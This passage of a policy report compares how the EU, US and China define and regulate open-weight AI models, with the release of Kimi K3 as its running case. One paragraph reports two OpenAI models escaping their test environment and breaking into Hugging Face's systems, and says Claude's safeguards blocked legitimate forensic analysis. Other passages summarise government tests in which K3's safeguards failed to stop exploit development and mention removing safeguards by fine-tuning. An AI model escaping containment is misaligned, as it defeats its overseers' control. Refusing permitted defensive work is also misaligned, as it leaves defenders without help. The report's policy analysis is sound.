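# Differing National Rules on Open AI Models and Their Effect on International Security Cooperation

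## Open model weights, national borders and security cooperation

A trained AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a very large file of numbers called weights, which together determine how the model responds to any input. A company can keep the file on its own computers and sell access to the model, which is then called closed, or publish the file for anyone to download, change and run, which makes the model open-weight. The published file is the same in every country, but the European Union, the United States, China and others define open models differently, place different requirements on the companies that release them, and disagree on whether publication is an export and whether foreign models are safe to use. Governments that want to work together on AI threats have to do so despite these differences.

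Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and offered it first as a service. The model immediately beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On 27 July Moonshot posted the weights on Hugging Face, an American website where developers usually post open models. The download was 1.56 terabytes, according to Taiwan's TechNews in *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). By early November the company had also posted a successor, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

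### How people run a published model

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card that accompanies the files, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which are essentially the model's weights. Most take up about four bits, or half a byte, so together they come to roughly 1.4 terabytes. To use the model, someone copies the files from the hosting platform, loads them into the memory of a large enough server and starts a program that feeds text through the network and returns the output. For each token (a word or part of one), K3 activates only 16 of its 896 "experts", which are sections of the network, and about 104 billion parameters in all. That saves computation but not much memory, since any expert may be needed next. The model is too large for a home computer, but a company, university or ministry with a rack of data-centre chips can run it, as can anyone who rents one.

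Whoever holds the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training the model further on new examples, such as legal documents in a language the developer neglected, at a small fraction of the original cost. Quantisation means rounding the weights to shorter numbers, so the model fits on cheaper machines with some loss of precision. People often publish the result as a new model, called a derivative, which others adapt in turn.

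An API instead lets a customer's software send text to a model on someone else's computers and get text back. The weights stay with the developer, who can log or block requests, close an account or change the model at any time. Moonshot sells access to K3 this way and also offers the weights for download. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese open models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), treats independence from the developer's own app and API as the practical meaning of open weights.

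Moonshot's release statement, *Kimi K3开放日*, permits anyone to use K3 for internal development or in products for end users, but refers other uses to the company's Kimi K3 License. "Open-source" is a stronger term than "open-weight" because it implies freedom to use, study, change and share a model. People disagree about how much a developer must disclose besides the weights for a model to count as open-source.

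### Risks and benefits of release

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank, that open-weight models have "no undo button". Anyone with a copy can keep copying it, whatever the developer or its government later decides. If a closed model has a dangerous flaw, its operator can switch it off, but if K3 had one, existing copies would remain wherever they were stored.

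Cheung and Wang (2026) note in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that once other people have modified a model's weights and passed them on, neither the developer nor its regulator can tell where they went. Licence terms do little to make up for this. Meta's licence explicitly prohibited military use of its open models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the models served Chinese military purposes.

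People who have the weights can also remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model, and some users weaken them by accident while adapting it for harmless purposes. K3's safeguards were already weak in at least one area, cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the two governments' testing bodies, examined the model together before its weights were released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or from attacking a simulated network.

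How much this matters for a model of K3's size is debatable. A senior engineer at Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that also publishes weights and trades as Z.ai, told Cheung and Wang that release changes little for China's security. The engineer said that most people lack the computing power to run such models at a threatening scale, and that the one actor that has it, the United States, already has stronger models. The engineer has an interest in that answer, and the argument leaves out well-funded groups that can rent servers. It also gets weaker as volunteers produce compressed versions. In a spring survey of its own platform, Hugging Face (2026) found that individuals and small collectives who compress, adapt and redistribute models now determine a meaningful part of what ordinary users can run.

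Users want open models for many of the same features that worry security officials. Researchers can test an open model without permission and repeat each other's experiments on the same unchanged weights. At the latest editions of the three main machine-learning conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's autumn report.

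Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, also an American company. Hugging Face's staff first tried to reconstruct the intrusion with Anthropic's Claude models, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because they did not distinguish between analysing an exploit and launching one. The staff then used an Nvidia-compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which helped them work out what had happened. Brookings cites the case to support its view that open models are not inherently less secure. It seems better evidence for the narrower claim that defenders sometimes need a model without the usual refusals, although attackers can download the same model.

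Governments value open weights most for the local control they give. A ministry or a bank that holds the weights can run the model offline on confidential data, and no foreign supplier can cut off its access. Cheung and Wang count this among Beijing's reasons for favouring open weights. Other states have also used Chinese models. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, built a recent model on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

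Open models can also cost less to use. In one software-engineering test that 凤凰网 reports, Z.ai's open GLM-5.3 solved 69% of the tasks at an average of $3.99 each, while the closed Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41. These prices don't include the work and expense of running a model oneself. In a developer survey for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the most common complaint about open models was the cost of infrastructure or computing, and open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Open models still give buyers an alternative to the few closed suppliers, whose dominance Brookings regards as a danger in itself.

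### Who makes open models and who uses them

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked about 1,500 open language models, found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. The size of the lead depends on what is counted. Meinhardt and colleagues found that Chinese developers had 17.1% of all downloads from Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers 15.8%. Both shares are probably low because about half of all downloads over the years have been of models by individuals and loose groups without a clear nationality. In March 2026, Hugging Face put the Chinese share over the past year at 41%. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports a preprint that looked only at popular new models and put China's share at 44.2% and the United States' at 27.9%.

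Qwen accounts for much of this. Fortune (2026) reported in August that it had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months. At that time, Google's models had 418 million downloads for 2026 and Meta's had 227 million. Hugging Face counted over 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March. Constellation Research quotes August figures of 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google, and Qwen's total had passed 170,000 by the end of November. Alibaba's own figure is above 300,000, but the company may be counting more loosely. Hugging Face's March total also rose above 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

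Downloads are a poor guide to who uses the most capable models, though. Automated systems inflate the counts for small models, and nobody can count the copies that run on private machines. Among models of known size, those under one billion parameters make up 83% of lifetime downloads and those above 100 billion only 1%, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer report. K3 has more than 100 billion parameters. Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models, is better evidence of heavier use. Mozilla found that eight of the ten busiest models there in August 2026 had open weights, and that seven of those eight came from China. The figures cover only requests sent through OpenRouter, so they exclude companies that buy directly from a closed supplier.

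National labels are also less clear than the percentages suggest. 腾讯科技 reports that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were Chinese models they had fine-tuned, compressed or converted for particular chips. Western developers including Meta, Mistral, Nvidia and Thinking Machines released notable open models of their own in the autumn.

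The lag between closed frontier models and open ones matters for security because it is roughly how much warning officials get between a dangerous ability first appearing in a closed model and anyone being able to download it. Hugging Face's autumn report put the lag at two to five months on a composite ranking. Mozilla cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, and its own calculation, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, gives 4.4 months. Özcan and colleagues note that Epoch's 2024 estimate was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. For hacking, UK AISI found that two leading Chinese open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*).

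Some observers thought K3 had nearly closed the gap. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that it had shrunk to something like "a matter of weeks" (in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). The joint British and American test suggests otherwise, at least for hacking. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, on any of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

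K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access, though the simulation had no active defenders. The gap averages a few months but varies widely on other tests. K3 came within a point of Claude Fable 5 on the software-engineering test above, but on a test of scientific work DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

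### Regulatory divergence and security cooperation

Regulatory divergence means that countries apply different definitions, thresholds, duties or prohibitions to the same model. Suppose one country requires safety tests for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, a second has no such requirement, and a third forbids its ministries to use the model. K3 would be the same 1.56-terabyte model in all three countries. When Özcan and colleagues compared the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom in mid-2025, they found no common standard for when a developer should release an advanced model openly. One company could freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Whether such differences weaken security is contested.

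Security cooperation is joint work by states on AI threats. It includes agreeing on common standards, such as a single test of whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, with a score above which no developer should publish the weights. It also includes sharing information about threats and incidents. For example, if police in one country find criminals using an altered copy of an open model against hospitals, they can send the technical traces to police abroad.

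States can also test models together, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Moonshot's K3. They published their assessment on 23 July, a week after the model was announced and four days before its weights were released. The assessment covered only hacking, and because of how the model was hosted, the testers could run only some of their usual evaluations.

The remaining option is coordinated enforcement, in which regulators in several countries might order the hosting platforms under their authority to remove the same file in the same week. A regulator acting alone would achieve less. Moonshot's model card, for example, links to both Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese platform, and the file could stay up on one if an order bound only the other.

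## What counts as an open model in law

Regulators in several countries would have to agree that a model is open before they could act on it together. Their laws and policies use different tests for openness. Some depend only on whether people can download the weights, while others also depend on the licence or on what else the developer has published.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The most demanding definition of an open model, the Open Source AI Definition, has no legal force. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that also maintains the standard definition of open-source software, released version 1.0 in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use a system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission", and to study, modify and share it. A licence that forbids military or commercial use does not qualify, whatever the reason for the ban. A licence may, however,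 require people who share a modified version to do so on the same terms.

The developer must publish the weights, the complete code used to train and run the model, and "data information" detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". For the data information, the developer must describe all of the training data, including any it cannot share, and list where others can get the rest, even if they have to pay for it, but it doesn't have to publish the data itself.

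Many open-source programmers thought this was too lenient. *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (Kazeeva, 2026), a legal comparison of the EU, the United States and China, quotes one critic: "if the data aren't open, then neither is the system". Another participant suggested separate labels for models with and without open data. The Open Source Initiative answers in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that training data is not equivalent to source code, because practitioners don't necessarily use it when they modify a trained model. That is true, but people also fine-tune models without the original training code, which the definition does require.

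The legal argument for leaving out the data is stronger. Copyright and privacy laws differ between countries, so a developer who can lawfully train on a dataset may have no right to share it. A hospital cannot publish its patients' records, but it can describe them well enough for another hospital to assemble a similar set. Kazeeva finds this compromise reasonable but warns that vague terms such as "sufficiently detailed" could let developers disclose very little. She also notes that few organisations have the hardware to rebuild a large model, however much its developer discloses.

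Few well-known commercial models qualify as open-source AI. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for organisations' open-source offices, give OLMo and Pythia as examples that do, and list Meta's Llama, Mistral's Mixtral and IBM's Granite among those that do not.

### The European Union's test

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has a looser test with legal consequences. Article 53(2) requires a "free and open-source licence" that lets people obtain the model, use it, change it and pass it on. The developer must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The model can qualify without published training code or data, though its developer must still publish a summary of the training content, as developers of closed models must.

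Kazeeva criticises the Act for never properly defining a free and open-source licence, and suspects the reason is that legislators added the open-source provisions late. Recital 102, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds to the ambiguity. One sentence lists the information that a developer should publish, and the next says that a licence is free and open-source "also when" it gives users certain freedoms, which makes the two conditions look like alternatives. But Article 53(2) joins them with "and", and in EU law an article prevails over a recital.

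Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. In its reading, these licence terms disqualify a model:

- a limit to research or non-commercial use;
- a ban on passing the model on;
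- a requirement for extra permission above a certain number of users;
- a requirement for a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

A developer can ask users to credit it and to share derivatives on the same terms. It can also verify users' identities, as long as it does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

Unlike the Open Source Initiative, the European Commission accepts some limits on use. A licence may restrict applications that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the limits are proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. But the Commission also writes in the same guidelines that a licence should allow use with no restrictions except those on credit and sharing terms. A developer whose licence bans weapons work therefore has a good argument that it qualifies, but cannot be certain.

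The developer must not charge for the model either, and the European Commission interprets charging broadly. Offering the model free to academics but not to companies counts as charging, and so does hosting it only on the developer's own website and showing advertisements there. Collecting users' personal data in return for access also counts, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security. The developer may still sell optional support or a premium version, so a company can probably sell API access to a model whose weights anyone can download for free.

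Moonshot does both with Kimi K3, but its licence may cause the model to fail the EU test. The Kimi K3 License covers uses other than internal development and end-user products. If it requires some users to ask for permission or pay, K3 fails the test even though anyone can download it.

A developer whose model meets the EU AI Act's conditions for open models is exempt from some documentation duties and, if it is based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable general-purpose models.

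### The American phrase "widely available"

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of powerful models with "widely available" weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that did the study, began by asking the public what the phrase meant. The agency described "open" and "widely available" as "terms without clear definition or consensus", as quoted by the trade group SIIA (2024).

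The definition in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) covers a dual-use foundation model whose weights "have been released openly to the public", whether by download or "through other mechanisms". It doesn't depend on the licence or on whether the code or data are disclosed.

The term "dual-use foundation model" narrows NTIA's definition considerably, though. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs very well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. One example is helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. A model with safeguards against such uses still meets the definition. A small, harmless model whose developer has published everything could therefore meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI but not NTIA's definition.

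Meeting the NTIA's definition created no duty or exemption. The NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights or ruling out future restrictions, and it recommended that the government monitor the risks. Özcan and colleagues note that President Trump rescinded the order that called for the study in January 2025.

California briefly considered its own definition. Early versions of SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill, described an open-source model as one "made freely available and that may be freely modified and redistributed". According to Kazeeva, this wording disappeared from the bill in August 2024, and the governor vetoed the bill in September. The state's later law on frontier models, SB 53, has no exemption for open ones. She finds that American rules generally either refer only to the availability of weights or use "open source" without clearly defining it.

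### Chinese drafts

China has no definition in force either, but legal experts there have proposed generous treatment for open models. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a scholars' draft, would exclude "free and open-source AI" from the law entirely. It would also protect providers of open-source foundation models from joint liability when they know that others are using their models illegally and do nothing. Its list of definitions does not include "open-source". The draft is listed as proposed but not enacted in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*.

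A different group of experts, Zhou, Cao and colleagues, did write a definition in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, issued in June 2025. The definition would require a developer to release the weights publicly under an open-source licence. "Depending on the technical characteristics", the developer would also have to provide suitable disclosure of the training data, a full description of the parameters, or safety and compliance documents. The model would have to be open enough to meet the practical needs of "lowering barriers to technological reuse, enabling local deployment, and permitting freedom of modification".

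Kazeeva notes that this would be the first statutory definition of open-source AI anywhere if China adopted it. She concedes that critics could call it vague but likes that it sets a purpose for openness instead of a fixed list of disclosures. That flexibility would also leave a foreign developer unsure what Chinese regulators expected it to disclose. The draft doesn't specify which licence terms disqualify a model.

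Qualifying as free and open source would bring a developer more legal benefits under the Chinese model law than under EU law. The developer's liability could be reduced or waived if it showed that its compliance system met national standards and that it had taken safety measures. It could also train on lawfully obtained copyrighted works without permission or payment, unless the copyright holder had objected.

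Chinese courts already have to decide cases involving open models without a statutory definition of the term. Just Security, an online law journal, describes a copyright-type infringement dispute over a service built on an open-source model, in which the court held that the defendant owed a duty of care for the content it generated.

According to the journal, the ruling suggests that selling or modifying an open model makes a company more responsible for what users do with it.

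### Three hard cases

Many commercial models come with a permissive licence but no account of the training data. One example is Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral published in December 2023 through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. The NTIA calls it a dual-use foundation model with widely available weights, while the OSPO Alliance's slides list Mixtral as non-compliant with the Open Source AI Definition. Such a model can pass the EU test if the developer also describes its architecture and use. It would probably pass the Chinese model law's test too, since the developer might be able to provide safety documents instead of data.

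Meta's Llama licences are the best-known case of a developer excluding certain users. From 2023, companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission from Meta, and some later licences withheld rights to certain models from people and companies based in the EU. The European Commission lists user thresholds among its disqualifying terms, and a regional exclusion conflicts with its view that anyone interested must be able to obtain the model. The Commission might have accepted Meta's ban on military use as a safety term if it had been the only restriction. The Open Source Initiative's definition rules out all three restrictions. NTIA's definition does not address them, and the agency counts Meta among the developers that have released widely available weights.

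Leaked weights are harder to classify. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked online in March 2023. NTIA's report chapter *AI Model Weights* cites the leak in discussing how people remove safeguards. A leaked model fails the EU test because its developer has granted no licence, and someone who reposts the file cannot grant rights they don't have. For a model with systemic risk, the European Commission treats the theft of weights as a serious incident that the developer must report.

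The Open Source Initiative leaves open whether weights need a licence, since they may be "free by their nature". A leak of the weights alone would still fail its definition, which also requires code and information about the training data. NTIA's wording is ambiguous about leaks. "Widely available" describes a leaked file that thousands of people have copied, but "released openly" suggests that the developer chose to publish it. GitHub, the code-hosting company, told the agency that wide availability also depends on whether people can find a file, so a leak that stayed within a small group might not count under either phrase.

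| Case | Open Source Initiative | EU AI Act, as read by the European Commission | NTIA | Model law by Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence, no training data disclosed | No | Yes, if free of charge and documented | Yes, if dual-use | Probably |
| Licence excludes large companies or regions | No | No | Yes, if dual-use | Unclear |
| Weights leaked | No | No | Unclear | No |

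### Labels and capabilities

Many specialists think that governments should worry less about whether a model is called open and more about what it can do. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) describe openness as a spectrum in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, a paper by 18 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. A developer can release weights, code, data and documentation separately, to different people and at different times. The experts argue that release decisions should depend on marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with search engines, existing models and other tools.

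This is persuasive for security purposes, because a criminal can do as much with a leaked or restrictively licensed model as with an equally capable one that meets every open-source standard. Özcan and colleagues also consider access to the weights more pressing than licence terms. Publishing the training data may help researchers find flaws, but withholding it does not make the weights any safer.

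However, a model's capability is harder to check than its licence, which a regulator can read before release. The NTIA acknowledges that most research covers models that are already public, so evidence that would justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release.

The label also matters wherever a law attaches an exemption to it, though in the EU it matters fairly little. Kazeeva argues that the EU exemption has little practical value, because a developer that met the Open Source Initiative's standard would anyway publish most of the information the exemption lets it withhold. She thinks it mainly benefits foreign developers, who no longer need a representative in the EU. The exemption also excludes models with systemic risk, so the most capable models gain nothing from the label.

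In China, the scholars' draft by Zhang and colleagues has no such limit. It would impose special supervision on "critical AI" and regular safety assessments on general-purpose AI, but it excludes free and open-source AI without an exception for either. If China enacted it as written, a developer could exempt a dangerous model from the law by publishing it under a qualifying licence. Because the draft does not define free and open-source AI, nobody could be sure which licences qualified.

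## Safety duties on developers who release weights

The European Union imposes the most detailed safety duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, and it applies the heaviest duties to open and closed models alike. The US government runs a voluntary review that reportedly leaves out open models, while California, New York and Illinois have passed binding laws. Chinese regulators mostly supervise the services that companies offer to the public, and have so far let developers publish weights.

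### The EU AI Act step by step

The AI Act's duties for model developers begin with general-purpose models. As a working test, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and was trained using more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs.

The duties fall on the provider, usually the company that developed the model and put it on the EU market. Uploading weights to a public repository counts as putting a model on the market, so a Beijing company that posts a model on Hugging Face has the same duties as one in Paris. A developer can avoid these duties by clearly excluding use in the EU. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that then builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider. A European start-up that ignored the exclusion could take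 on duties meant for the original developer without having the training records needed to fulfil them.

Article 53 gives every provider four duties: keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model of its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the model qualifies as open-source, its developer needs only the copyright policy and the summary, which saves some paperwork. The documentation follows a standard form that covers datasets, computing and energy use, and developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to storing it for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

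The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure for a general-purpose model. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model lacks the capabilities the threshold is meant to capture. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code said they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models, because the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

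Developers of these models have four further duties under Article 55, whether or not they publish the weights:

- test the model by standard methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion.

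### What the Code of Practice expects of open models

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out a procedure for meeting these general duties. Signing it is voluntary and does not prove compliance with the Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers who sign to first write a framework that defines tiers of risk and explains which they will accept. They must confirm the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

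The developer then identifies the risks of the particular model, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code allows release only once the risks are acceptable. After release, the developer has to keep running lighter tests, monitor the model and take account of incidents.

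A developer must also reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works, such as when safeguards have become materially less effective. For an open model, that could happen within days if someone uploads a version with the safeguards removed. The developer could hardly claim that this was unforeseeable, since it must consider how people are likely to use its models over the next year (Samwald et al.).

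The Code acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor open models after release. Özcan and colleagues write that the Code therefore encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, one safeguard it suggests is phased access, which begins with an API for registered users and widens after successful monitoring. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in this order but left 11 days between the two steps, which is very little time to learn how people misuse a model.

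Signatories also need safeguards that withstand attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning, and must take into account how they plan to release the model. The developer of a closed model can combine refusal training with filters on its own servers. Neither is reliable once people have the weights, so the developer of an open model has to show that the model would pose an acceptable risk without these safeguards, perhaps because its training data excluded dangerous material.

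The Code's security rules are more lenient. Developers must protect the weights only until they publish or securely delete them. A model is also exempt if the weights of a more capable one can already be downloaded, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. As open models improve, more closed ones will qualify.

Open weights can also help a developer avoid an outside evaluation. Signatories must normally let independent experts test their models, unless they can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. An encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, explains that showing this requires detailed knowledge of the other model's architecture and test results. A developer usually has that only for its own models and possibly for open ones.

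### Responsibility for modified models

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original figure is unavailable, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*.

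The European Commission calls this approach pragmatic because people who make minor changes to a model have no provider duties. For example, a university that fine-tunes a model on legal Latin does not have to write a risk assessment. But the amount of compute used to change a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the result is. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train it, so a person who does this and publishes the result stays far below the limit. The original developer may have to consider that version in its own risk assessment, but the Act does not require the person who made it to assess it.

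### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers should worry Meta or Alibaba, which do a lot of business in Europe. A foreign start-up with no European revenue or staff has less to lose, and its weights may already be on thousands of computers by the time the Commission acts.

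The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, changed little for developers who publish weights. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) puts the delay at 16 months. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* attributes the original proposal to slow progress on the technical standards that companies would use to comply.

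A company that builds hiring software on an open model therefore has more time to comply, but the developer of the model does not. The software gets no open-source exemption, because the Act exempts free and open-source systems only if they fall outside its high-risk, prohibited and transparency categories. Legislators also used the Omnibus to ban AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent.

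### The US federal review

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed as Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, gives officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Developers can let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order does not mention open weights, and it rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for publishing or distributing a model.

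The exclusion of open models appeared in the framework itself, which the administration finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed the models it covers among the unknowns for outsiders. Public knowledge of the exclusion comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites several people briefed at the White House, who said that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

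Press accounts differ on whether the exemption extends to foreign models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes it as covering open models by American companies. The discrepancy probably matters little in practice, because the framework depends on companies wanting good relations with the US government. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

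American developers of open models had lobbied for the exemption. A representative of one such developer, Reflection AI, argued for it at a meeting on 9 June, according to the newsletter Interconnects. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) posted in August presented open weights as good for competition and for American technological leadership. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. Yet Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out when they previewed the framework. Many of these developers have therefore not seen it.

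The exclusion makes some sense if the review is mainly meant to give defenders a head start. During the 30 days, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs who uses it. Trusted partners can later use it to find and fix flaws in important systems before the public gets access. Publishing the weights ends that head start, but the developer of an open model could keep it secure for 30 days before release just as easily. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) predicts that the exclusion will become harder to defend if open models approach closed ones in hacking ability.

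CAISI's work on K3 also showed that the government can test an open model before release. The centre has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI as well. Tanner and colleagues write that it is unclear whether this work will feed into the new framework or run separately.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed a further voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The signatories include the heads of Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights. Because the promises concern how a company runs itself, they should in principle cover its open releases too. Trump called the accord "morally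 binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court.

### California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, state laws impose the binding duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

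SB 53 has no exemption for open models, and its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which fits an open release. Some duties allow for openness. For example, a developer's framework has to cover the security of unreleased weights, but not of weights the developer has chosen to publish.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier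 AI* (2026).

Meta exceeds the revenue threshold whether it publishes weights or sells access, but a start-up with little revenue could publish an equally capable model without having to write the safety framework that California and New York require of Meta. The damage an open-weight model can do depends on its abilities and on who downloads it, and hardly at all on the developer's revenue. This undermines the case for sparing small firms the compliance costs, which assumes that their mistakes will also be small.

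A developer subject to several of these laws may be able to meet many of their requirements with one document. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the EU Code and to a lesser extent on SB 53 and companies' existing safety policies. Incident-reporting deadlines still differ, and under the EU Code they range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to someone's health.

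The state laws may not last. The University of Turku reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI model development and from holding developers liable for what third parties do with their models. The limit on liability would particularly benefit companies that publish weights, since almost everything done with an open model after its release is done by third parties.

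### China and the United Kingdom

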